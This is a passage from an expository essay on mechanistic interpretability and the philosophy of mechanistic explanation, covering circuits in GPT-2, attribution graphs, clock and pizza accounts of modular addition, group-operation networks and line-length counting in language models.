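Language models do contain such duplicates. Kevin Wang and colleagues found some in 2022, when they described how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, in which Kristi gives a mango to "Juana". This was then one of the most complete accounts of a behaviour in a language model, and it is still the standard example of a graph that describes a mechanism. The nodes are 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. An edge means that one head's output affects what a later head attends to or copies. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into seven classes:

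- three duplicate-token heads, which act at the second "Kristi" and detect that the name has occurred before;
- two previous-token heads, which mark the word after the first "Kristi" as following that name;
- four induction heads, which use these marks to detect the same repetition by another route;
- four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Kristi), which carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "Kristi";
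- three name-mover heads, which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output;
- two negative name-mover heads, which make the name they attend to less likely;
- eight backup name-mover heads, which copy the name if the usual name movers are disabled.

This graph has components with different activities, arranged in an order that produces the answer, so it is a mechanistic explanation by most philosophers' standards. Craver asks what a network model is supposed to explain, and here it is the choice between two names.

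Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for such a circuit. Let F be the average gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong name. *Faithfulness* compares F for the whole model M with F for the circuit C running alone. The gap was 3.56 for the model and about 3.1 for the circuit, or 87% as large. *Completeness* requires

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

to be small for every set K of the circuit's nodes, where C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model without those nodes. *Minimality* requires every node in the circuit to make a difference once some set of the others is gone.

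Of the two heads that send a and b, a circuit that contains only b is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Its output is 1, like the network's, but if we disable b in both, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the network's stays at 1. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small, the gap between the names shrank by only about 5%, because the backup heads took over. A circuit without the backups could have been faithful, but researchers using it would have expected disabling the name movers to destroy the behaviour.

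Their own circuit did well when they chose K at random. But when they searched for unfavourable sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed greatly, so even the full list of 26 heads is somewhat incomplete.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

To run a circuit alone, researchers can set the outputs of all the other parts of the network to zero, to an average, or to the values they had on another input. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that seemingly minor choices of this kind can greatly change a circuit's score.

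Suppose a network answers "yes" if u + v is greater than 3, where u is 1 or −1 depending on the question and v is always 3. A proposed circuit contains only the part that computes u. If we replace v with its average, which is 3, the circuit gets every question right. If we replace v with zero, the sum never exceeds 3, so the circuit always answers "no" and is right only when "no" is the answer. Both scores are correct, but setting v to zero requires the circuit to supply a constant that the average would have supplied. This is why Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on how one removes the rest of the network.

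Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the removed heads with averages over similar sentences with other names, so those heads could still contribute information that such sentences share, such as that a name should come next. The 87% figure is for choosing the right name, and predicting the word "Juana" from scratch would require more of the network.

A circuit can also do the task better than the model it is meant to describe. Leaving the negative name movers out of the circuit would widen the gap between the two names, but they are part of how GPT-2 small works. A 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues therefore gives separate scores for how well a circuit performs and how closely it matches the full model.

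Some researchers have instead checked a new circuit by counting how many nodes or edges it shares with one found earlier. Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov argued against this in 2024. They compared two fast methods that estimate the effect of every edge from the network's gradients. Both methods found circuits that overlapped heavily with those found by slower interventions, but the circuits from one method were clearly less faithful. For example, if a circuit has 100 edges and only one of them connects to the output, a copy missing that edge shares 99% of the original's edges but cannot affect the output.

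Low overlap is also an unreliable sign that two circuits work differently, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed that circuits with little overlap can be interchangeable. To find out whether two graphs describe the same mechanism, a researcher has to intervene on both and compare the results.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head is a large component that may be involved in many behaviours, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* out of features. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which substitutes for a model's MLP blocks and has millions of features, only a few of them active at a time. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs activations at one place and doesn't imitate what a block does to them. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones.

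Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, even the best replacement was a poor substitute, choosing the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. Agreement would probably be higher on easy text, because the team had selected prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. At each point, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output back in. They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence for the graph.

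The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position in the text, the possible outputs, and the corrections, which the team calls *error nodes*. The weight of an edge from node s to feature t is

A = aw

where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t on this prompt. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. For example, suppose that a feature receives signals from two others with activations of 2 and 3, through connections of 0.5 and −0.2. The edges then have weights of 1 and −0.6. If an error node adds 0.3, the feature's input is 0.7. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph leaves the source of that 0.3 unexplained.

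Unlike the edges in the worm's wiring diagram, these edges describe what happened on one prompt and can have different weights on the next. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated connections that hold for every prompt, but some of the large ones join features that are never active together, so they exist in the weights but don't affect what the model does.

A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain. Researchers then group features by hand into a few labelled boxes, because Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method good enough. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also takes images, likewise relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. The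 simple diagrams that readers see are therefore partly an expert's interpretation of the graph.

### Testing an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues test these interpretations by changing features in the original model. One graph shows Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 along separate paths. One path computes the last digit of the sum, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, while others approximate the sum's size. The features for the exact answer, 95, combine the last digit with the approximate size.

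If this is right, interfering with the last digits should change the last digit of the answer and leave its size roughly alone. When the team reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which would fit if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But if that were the explanation, reversing "ends in 9" should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, and it answered 91. The experiment therefore supports the separate paths, but not a simple account of what the model does when one of them fails.

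Across prompts, the team found that such tests generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. But the tests also keep attention patterns fixed, so the graph omits any influence that works by changing where a head attends, and the tests would not reveal the omission.

In the name-choosing task, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small change what the name movers attend to, so an attribution graph with fixed attention could show "Juana" moving to the end of the sentence without showing why the heads copied that name rather than "Kristi". Ameisen and colleagues suspected a similar gap in a graph of how a language model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, perhaps because its main role is to affect attention. Later in 2025, members of the team published an extension that traces a head's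 attention back to pairs of features.

Error nodes give a rough measure of how much else is missing. The *completeness score* is, roughly, the share of the influence on the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than from error nodes. (This is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' test of the same name.) The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder designs on 100 prompts, and the best scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement.

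The two scores differ so much because small gaps accumulate. If 90% of the influence at each step comes from known sources, then over five steps the share from known sources falls to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A graph can therefore account for nearly all the input to each feature and still leave over a third of the influence on the answer unexplained.

Anthropic has released software for making these graphs, and researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind, describe replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their published examples come from these successes, so even convincing examples don't mean that the next prompt will produce a readable graph.

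### Clusters in the weights

Graph statistics can be computed without interpreting individual nodes. In 2021, Daniel Filan and colleagues asked whether trained networks divide into clusters, groups of units that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest. They represented units as nodes and connections as edges, and weighted each edge by the absolute value of the network's weight, so excitatory and inhibitory connections are treated the same.

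Researchers measure clustering by dividing the units into groups. For each group, they add up the weights of the edges that leave it and divide by the sum of its members' total edge weights. The sum of these ratios is the *normalised cut*, and a lower value means clearer clusters. Filan and colleagues found that trained networks were usually more clustered than untrained ones, and often more clustered than networks with the same weights randomly rearranged, so training evidently affects how the weights are arranged as well as their sizes.

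It is less clear what the clusters do. The normalised cut can change even when the network's outputs do not. For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, divided into two groups with one of each. If the weights from inputs to hidden units are 5 within a group and 1 between groups, and all weights from hidden units to outputs are 3, the normalised cut is 8/24 + 8/24, or about 0.67. Multiplying the weights into the hidden units by 3 and dividing the weights out of them by 3 lowers the normalised cut to 8/40 + 8/40, or 0.4. If the hidden units only replace negative numbers with zero, the network still computes exactly the same outputs.

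If two networks differ only in how their units are scaled, one can look more modular than the other when described as a graph, even though every input has the same effect on every output in both. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting all units on a common scale first. They still have to disable a cluster to find out whether it has a distinct function.

### Predicting mistakes from a graph

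In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used statistics from attribution graphs to predict when a model makes a mistake. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems step by step, made a graph for each step, and kept the nodes and edges responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. The nodes and edges mean much the same as in Anthropic's graphs, except that each transcoder replaces only one layer's MLP block.

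They then trained a classifier on three families of statistics. The first describes the output and the size of the graph, such as the probability of the model's top choice and the number of features that remain. The second describes the nodes, such as how active they are and which layers they are in. The third describes the graph's shape, including its density (the share of possible edges that are present) and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

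Zhao and colleagues tested this on logical expressions, arithmetic, and a collection of school mathematics problems. The scores below are the percentage chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be an error than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Classifier trained on | Logic | Arithmetic | School problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
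| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| School problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The classifier beat every other method when Zhao and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of problem, but it would still be awkward to use for catching mistakes. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and catching 95% of those meant also flagging 37% of the correct steps. In 1,000 steps, it would catch about 11 mistakes and raise about 370 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues do not propose it for practical use, partly because making the graphs takes so much computation.

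Transfer between tasks was poor, and twice it was worse than guessing. If a general defect in a graph's shape caused errors in reasoning, we would expect better transfer. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance, so a single classifier can learn several patterns of error, but the patterns seem to differ between tasks.

Statistics about the graph's shape also mattered least of the three families. Removing them lowered the score on arithmetic only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing those about the nodes lowered it to 88.3. Most of the predictive power evidently comes from which features are active and how strongly, and much of the rest from simple counts and the model's uncertainty.

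### Whether the statistic explains the mistake

Another reason to doubt that these statistics describe the cause of an error is that Zhao and colleagues made each graph at the last token of the finished step, when the model had already written the mistake. Each graph therefore traces what led to the model's next prediction. Graphs made just before the step gave a lower score on arithmetic, 86.0, but this is still well above the best method without graphs. These earlier graphs are better candidates for describing a cause because what they capture was present before the error.

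Some of the statistics measure the influence of error nodes, so a classifier could learn to recognise steps on which the transcoders fit badly. This might well help it predict mistakes, because unusual activity could accompany them, but the classifier would then be detecting a property of the researchers' description of the model.

Zhao and colleagues intervened in two cases. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers used its most informative statistics to find a highly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to 14 and went on to the right answer, 147. In the other case, the model turned −(5 + 36) into −42. When they strengthened a multiplication feature,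 the model instead multiplied 41 by −1, giving −41.

These are good mechanistic explanations, but only of two mistakes. The first mistake happened because a particular component was active too early. Zhao and colleagues changed a feature rather than a structural property, so their conclusion that the structural signatures themselves are causally involved in errors does not follow. Setting a feature to zero removes its edges, which may alter the density of the graph as a side effect.

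Kostić requires that the outcome depend on the topological property. To test this better, researchers could look for a second set of features whose removal changes the density by the same amount but leaves the multiplication feature alone. If only removing the multiplication feature corrects the answer, density was a symptom. If many different changes in density correct it, the case for a topological explanation would be much stronger.

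A missing path is a more promising explanation than density. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a long or absent path from the prompt to the output may mean the model isn't using part of the problem. If the network has no path from the last 7 in the expression to the answer, the answer can't depend on that 7. But a path missing from the graph may still exist in the network, because pruning can remove weak paths and a graph with fixed attention omits any path that works by changing where a head attends. Testing the explanation would still require changing the 7 in the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

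## When several mathematical descriptions fit the same network

Two descriptions of a network may express the same mechanism in different terms, or they may describe different mechanisms. Small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks make it easier to tell these cases apart, since researchers can test them on every possible input. Even so, research teams have explained the same networks in different ways.

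### Two ways to add on a clock face

The most studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 (mod 12).

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which works with sines and cosines, to describe how a small transformer does this. On their account, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. With twelve numbers, each step around the circle is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, the same direction as 60°, where 2 is.

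The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it has to multiply them to add the angles:

cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° cos 150° − sin 270° sin 150° = 0.5

The sine of the sum works similarly. One could also describe this step as multiplying two complex numbers or two rotation matrices. These are different notations for the same arithmetic, so no experiment on the network could distinguish between them.

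Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use another method, which they call the pizza algorithm. It starts with the same circle but averages the two positions. The number 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at about (−0.87, 0.5), so their midpoint is at about (−0.43, −0.25). This point is inside the circle, in the direction 210° and at a distance of 0.5 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is again 60°. (The midpoint always lies either halfway between the two angles or directly opposite that direction, and doubling the angle gives the same result in both cases.)

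Only the clock method works when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, which has no direction, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2. But 9 + 3 = 0 and 8 + 2 = 10, so the midpoint can't determine the answer. The clock method adds the angles instead, which gives 270° + 90° = 360° for the first pair and 240° + 60° = 300° for the second.

The same difference appears in the scores that the two methods give to each possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

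clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. The pizza score has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.5 for the pair 9 and 5, and zero for numbers opposite each other on the circle.

This suggests that two descriptions compete if they predict different results under some intervention. The clock and the pizza compete in this sense, unlike the complex numbers and the rotation matrices.

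### Leaving a network with one circle

A trained network usually has several circles, each with its own frequency, which determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are. Inputs that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. A pizza network can therefore get every sum right, so its ordinary answers don't show which method it uses.

Zhong and colleagues dealt with this by removing all but one circle from the embeddings, the vectors that represent the network's input numbers. They studied addition modulo 59 in two transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but the midpoint of the most nearly opposite pairs is only about 2.7% of the way from the centre to the edge.

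With one circle left, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza account predicts. Its overall accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference between the inputs, and it reached 100% with three circles.

The pizza formula also explained over 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores when it had one circle. The clock formula explained about 75%, which would seem like a good fit without the pizza formula for comparison. Most pairs of numbers are not close to opposite, so a description that fails only for nearly opposite pairs can still fit well on average.

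A pizza network depends only on the average of its two inputs, so a small change to either embedding should have the same effect on the scores. In a clock network, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues also tested for this difference by measuring how closely the effect of changing one embedding matched the effect of changing the other, on a scale where 100% means the two effects always point in the same direction. The match was 99.4% for the constant-attention network and 33.4% for the one with ordinary attention.

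They also found that pizza networks tend to acquire extra circles that help with opposite pairs. On a twelve-hour clock, suppose the extra circle has steps of 60° instead of 30°. Then 9 and 3 are both at 180°, and 8 and 2 are both at 120°. The directions opposite these midpoints are 0° and 300°, where the correct answers, 0 and 10, sit on the original circle. This rule would give wrong answers for inputs close together on the original circle, but there the original circle's contribution is large enough to outweigh it.

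Zhong and colleagues could make training favour the clock method or the pizza method by varying how much the attention weights could depart from constant. They suspect that some networks in between use the clock method for some circles and the pizza method for others. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings, so the choice between clock and pizza doesn't cover every network. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work.

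### Filling in a step

In the pizza account, the network doubles an angle, but Zhong and colleagues checked this only by listing the MLP block's output for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the doubling as numerical integration, in which a sum over many neurons approximates an integral.

Suppose the midpoint is at distance r and angle θ, and each neuron has a preferred direction φ. The neuron outputs r cos(θ − φ) if this is positive and zero otherwise. If the next layer gives that output a weight of cos 2φ, then adding up neurons with evenly spaced preferred directions approximates

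∫ max(0, r cos(θ − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = (2/3) r cos 2θ

where the integral runs over the whole circle. The result contains the doubled angle, although no neuron doubles anything. It also contains r, which is where the extra factor in the pizza score comes from. With only twelve neurons, the gap between the sum and the integral is never more than 8% of the integral's largest value.

The MLP block performs doubling, and its neurons do this by integration, so the two accounts are compatible. The more detailed integration account also helps predict what will happen if someone removes half of those neurons, which the pizza account leaves open.

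### Whether clock and pizza networks are one kind

Two later papers, by overlapping teams, argue that clock and pizza networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets one replace a sum with several easier ones. To find 9 + 5 (mod 12), for example, one can find the sum modulo 3 and modulo 4, which is 2 in both cases. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4 is 2, so the answer is 2.

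This doesn't work exactly for 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with frequencies. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a range of answers that are neighbours on that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and adding up their contributions gives one answer a clearly higher score than the rest. They prove that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for a modulus of 59, five randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer ahead of all others by more than a tenth of its own score.

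This account is consistent with that of Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that can be implemented in different ways, and they count clock and pizza circuits as two implementations. When they derive the number of frequencies, they model a network's scores as a sum of terms like cos(w(a + b − c)). This model covers both kinds of network because it omits the factor that distinguishes a pizza from a clock.

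Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the two kinds of network use equivalent representations, and that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". Their starting point is a formula for the input to a neuron in the first MLP layer:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the neurons' inputs depend only on the average of the two embeddings. Plotting these inputs for all pairs of numbers gives a flat disc, like the pizza. If φ and φ′ vary independently, the plot is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

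Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used topology to distinguish these shapes in hundreds of networks. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and encloses a hollow space. Networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention mostly had discs in the first layer. In a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in each. A network that joins the two embeddings end to end, instead of adding them, had a torus. Since flattening a torus can give the disc, they regard all these networks as one family.

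Clock networks do contain the discs, but that doesn't show that the two mechanisms are the same. If a and b are opposite and φ equals φ′, the two cosines cancel in every neuron. A network that used only the disc would therefore have almost no signal for nearly opposite pairs. Yet when Zhong and colleagues reduced their clock network to one circle, it did not do notably worse on those pairs, so it must have been using something besides the disc.

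In their appendices, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also respond to a term in a + b, which a clock would need. This term is a likely candidate for what the network relies on when the disc gives no answer, even if it accounts for very little of the variance. Their calculations also show that the two kinds of network still differ strongly, on average, in how evenly they respond to changes in their two inputs, although this measure can't classify every network.

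They did not intervene on the networks. To help settle the matter, a researcher could take a clock network with one circle, remove everything in the first MLP layer except the disc, and test the nearly opposite pairs. If the network fails on those pairs, the part outside the disc was performing the clock computation. If it still succeeds, the usual reason for calling it a clock is wrong.

### Combining shuffles

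Modular addition is a group operation, which is a rule that combines two things into a third of the same kind and meets a few other conditions. Following one shuffle of a pack of cards with a second is also a group operation. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and a network can learn to output the single shuffle equivalent to any two in succession. Researchers have disagreed about how networks do this, too.

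In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda explained these networks using irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and chooses the shuffle whose reverse comes closest to undoing the product. The clock algorithm fits this pattern, with rotations as the matrices.

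In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and rejected this explanation. They found that nearly every neuron sorts shuffles into cosets, which are equal-sized sets of shuffles that share a property. For example, one coset contains all the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

A neuron can detect this coset without multiplying matrices. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to some place k. The second shuffle brings a card to place 1 from some place j. The combined shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 1 only if j and k are the same. Stander and colleagues give an example of a neuron with these inputs:

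| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the first shuffle, if k is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from the second shuffle, if j is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two inputs cancel exactly when j equals k. Otherwise, the combined shuffle puts the card somewhere else. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a finishing place, and knowing which hold is enough to identify the shuffle.

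Both accounts fit one part of the network, and there the two teams describe the same mechanism. A shuffle is even or odd according to the number of swaps it takes, and two shuffles of the same type combine into an even one. The even shuffles form one coset and the odd shuffles form another. Writing +1 for even and −1 for odd, and multiplying these numbers when shuffles are combined, also gives an irreducible representation whose matrices have a single entry.

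Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the network multiplies matrices, but Stander and colleagues found no evidence of this except for matrices with one entry. Stander and colleagues tested their own account by intervening on 128 trained networks. Exchanging the networks' left and right embeddings reduced accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input reduced it to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%, as expected if the output depends on whether the inputs cancel.

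Their most interesting intervention changed the neurons' activation function. These neurons output zero whenever their total input is negative, so in the example above a neuron can't distinguish a total of −2 from 0. When Stander and colleagues made the neurons output the absolute value instead, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss, a measure of error, fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. They point out that the matrix account does not predict this improvement, but it doesn't predict the opposite either, because Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how the neurons multiply the matrices. The result therefore supports the coset account without refuting the matrix account.

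### Testing an explanation with a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) cast further doubt on these interventions by repeating them on a network to which the coset explanation cannot apply. The results went in the same direction. Evidently many networks would break if someone reversed one of their two inputs, whatever the details of their mechanism. Wu and colleagues conclude that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

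They also combined the two accounts. They found small sets of vectors in the networks' weights that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For five cards, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each place, and the matrix for a shuffle rearranges the vectors in the same way that the shuffle rearranges the cards. A neuron measures how far each vector extends along a fixed direction, which gives five numbers like those in the table.

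This combined account is more specific than either of the earlier ones. The five vectors add up to zero, so the five numbers must too, as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 do. The coset account alone would also allow a neuron to use 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 for one input and their negatives for the other, since these cancel in the same cases. Under the representation account alone, a neuron could respond differently to two shuffles that do the same thing to the card in question. Wu and colleagues prove that neurons that meet both conditions must have the structure they found.

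It also explains why networks learn one of the representations for five cards much more often than another with matrices of the same size, a difference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common representation needs a set of only five vectors, while the other needs at least ten. The network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the first takes at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

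Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network is, rather than by relying on interventions. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the right answer's lead over the next-best score. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network could reduce that lead. If the lead is 10 points and the limit is 7, the real network must give the right answer. If the limit is 12, the network may still be right, but the program can't guarantee it.

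Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give a perfect guarantee, so a proof is interesting only if it takes less work. In the idealised network, the lead is the same for every pair, so the program has to run that network only once. The whole proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair.

Wu and colleagues did this for 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but could guarantee nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks without a guarantee did depart from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. All 100 networks fitted the earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so those descriptions would not have revealed that the team understood only about half of the networks. A proof that relied on cosets alone guaranteed nothing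 for any network.

A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program has to use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. The coset account might be true but leave too much unspecified to guarantee anything. A successful proof is much better evidence than a successful intervention like those Stander and colleagues used, because the proof covers every input and limits how far the weights can depart from the idealised network. For a language model, though, nobody can list all the inputs or define the right answer to most of them.

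### Counting characters in a line

Some language model tasks have clear right answers. For example, to continue a text whose lines have a fixed maximum width, a model has to predict where each line will end. This is harder than it sounds, because the model receives tokens of varying length and gets no image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

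Gurnee and colleagues describe the mechanism in two ways. The first description uses a family of features, each active over a certain range of character counts. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that are each active when an animal is in a particular place. In the second, geometric description, the counts lie along a smooth curve in activation space, which they call a manifold, and the features divide this curve into sections. The model adds up token lengths to find its position on the curve, and attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line. The team supported this account by intervening on the model, and also found character sequences that make it miscount.

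A circle can show how a twist might help, although the model's curves need not be circles. Suppose a count of n characters sits at an angle of 3n° on one circle, and a line width of m characters sits at 3m° on a matching circle. If an attention head rotates the counts by 15° and then compares the two positions, they match best when the line has exactly five characters left. The same rotation works for every line width. A description in terms of features would have to list the matching pairs, such as a count of 55 with a width of 60 and a count of 75 with a width of 80.

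The two descriptions match when the count changes normally. As the count rises from 20 to 60, the state moves along the curve, and the features for the counts in between become active in turn. But the features only approximate the curve. If there are features for counts of 20 and 40, and both are half active at 30, their sum points in the right direction but is 13% too short. With features at every tenth character, it would be about 3% too short. How finely the features divide the curve depends partly on the researchers' choices.

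The descriptions can disagree about states that the model never reaches on its own. Suppose a researcher activates the features for 20 and 60 characters, each at half strength. These features lie at 60° and 180° on the circle. Their average lies at 120°, the direction for 40 characters, but only half as far from the centre. If later parts of the model use only the angle, the model should behave as though the line had 40 characters, whereas if they respond to each feature separately, there should be no special response to 40. The curve and the features are then competing accounts of how the model uses its character count, even though they plot the count equally well.

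Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same representation in models with public weights, from Pythia 410M to Gemma 2 9B. They report that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks, which is a reason not to assume that every large model counts the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does. They also compared the counting features with automatically generated descriptions of them and found that the descriptions can be wrong in several ways. A feature for 40 to 50 characters can be active on almost any word, so it would be hard to recognise from only a list of the words that activate it.

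### Several models of one mechanism

Hochstein (2015), in *One mechanism, many models*, proposes that a mechanistic explanation can be distributed over several models. Hochstein rejects two common views of what makes a model mechanistic. On the first, roughly, a model has to represent a system *as* a mechanism, with its parts and their organisation, which is close to what 3M requires. On the second, it only has to be a model *of* something that is in fact a mechanism. In a later article, Hochstein argues that no model can meet every goal of explanation by itself, so the explanation comes from a collection of models that support one another.

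This describes the pizza networks well. The formula for the scores helps predict which sums will fail, and the integral explains how neurons produce the doubled angle. Both involve the midpoint's distance from the centre, so each constrains the other. Wu and colleagues' vectors link cosets and representations in the same way, but only if we drop the claim that the network multiplies matrices. That claim could not be part of the collection because it conflicts with what they found the neurons doing.

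Being useful for something is therefore not enough for a model to belong in a collection. The clock formula accounts for 75% of the variation in a pizza network's scores and correctly identifies the answer to most sums, but for a network with one circle it gives the wrong prediction about opposite numbers. Adding it to the pizza formula would make the explanation worse. If a network uses a clock for one circle and a pizza for another, however, both formulas are needed, each applied to its own circle, to predict which sums would fail after a particular circle is removed.

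Hochstein (2025) argues in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that philosophers' disputes about mechanisms come partly from running distinct questions together. The dispute over clocks and pizzas partly does the same. It involves three separate questions: whether two networks follow the same general strategy, whether their first layers have the same shape, and whether they fail in the same way after the same damage. The answer could well be yes to the first two and no to the third. Even if two networks have failed in the same way in every test so far, that may only mean that nobody has tried the right intervention. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for one tiny network, which shows how much an incomplete set of tests can leave open.

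## Choosing the components and describing their organisation

A formula or a graph can describe a network accurately without determining what the network's parts are. To describe a mechanism, researchers have to choose components and then work out how they depend on one another. Some philosophers think that choosing components is impossible in certain systems.

### Systems that resist division

Herbert Simon sorted systems by how strongly their components interact. In a *decomposable* system, the interactions are negligible, and in a *nearly decomposable* one they are weak but not negligible. In a *non-decomposable* system, there is as much interaction between components as there is activity inside them.

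Two flats with two rooms each can illustrate near decomposability. Suppose heat flows between the rooms of a flat at a rate of 1, and through the wall between facing rooms at a rate of 0.01. A temperature difference inside a flat then fades at a rate of about 2, while the difference between the flats' average temperatures fades at a rate of only 0.02. For a short while, each flat behaves as if it were alone, and later it affects the other only through its average temperature. If heat crossed the wall at a rate of 1 as well, the difference between the averages would also fade at a rate of 2, and two facing rooms would make as good a unit as two rooms in the same flat.

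William Bechtel and Robert Richardson argued in 1993 that non-decomposable systems lie beyond the scope of mechanistic explanation. Researchers often use the strength of interactions to draw the boundaries between components. If everything interacts about equally, they can still divide the system into parts, but they will struggle to say what each part contributes.

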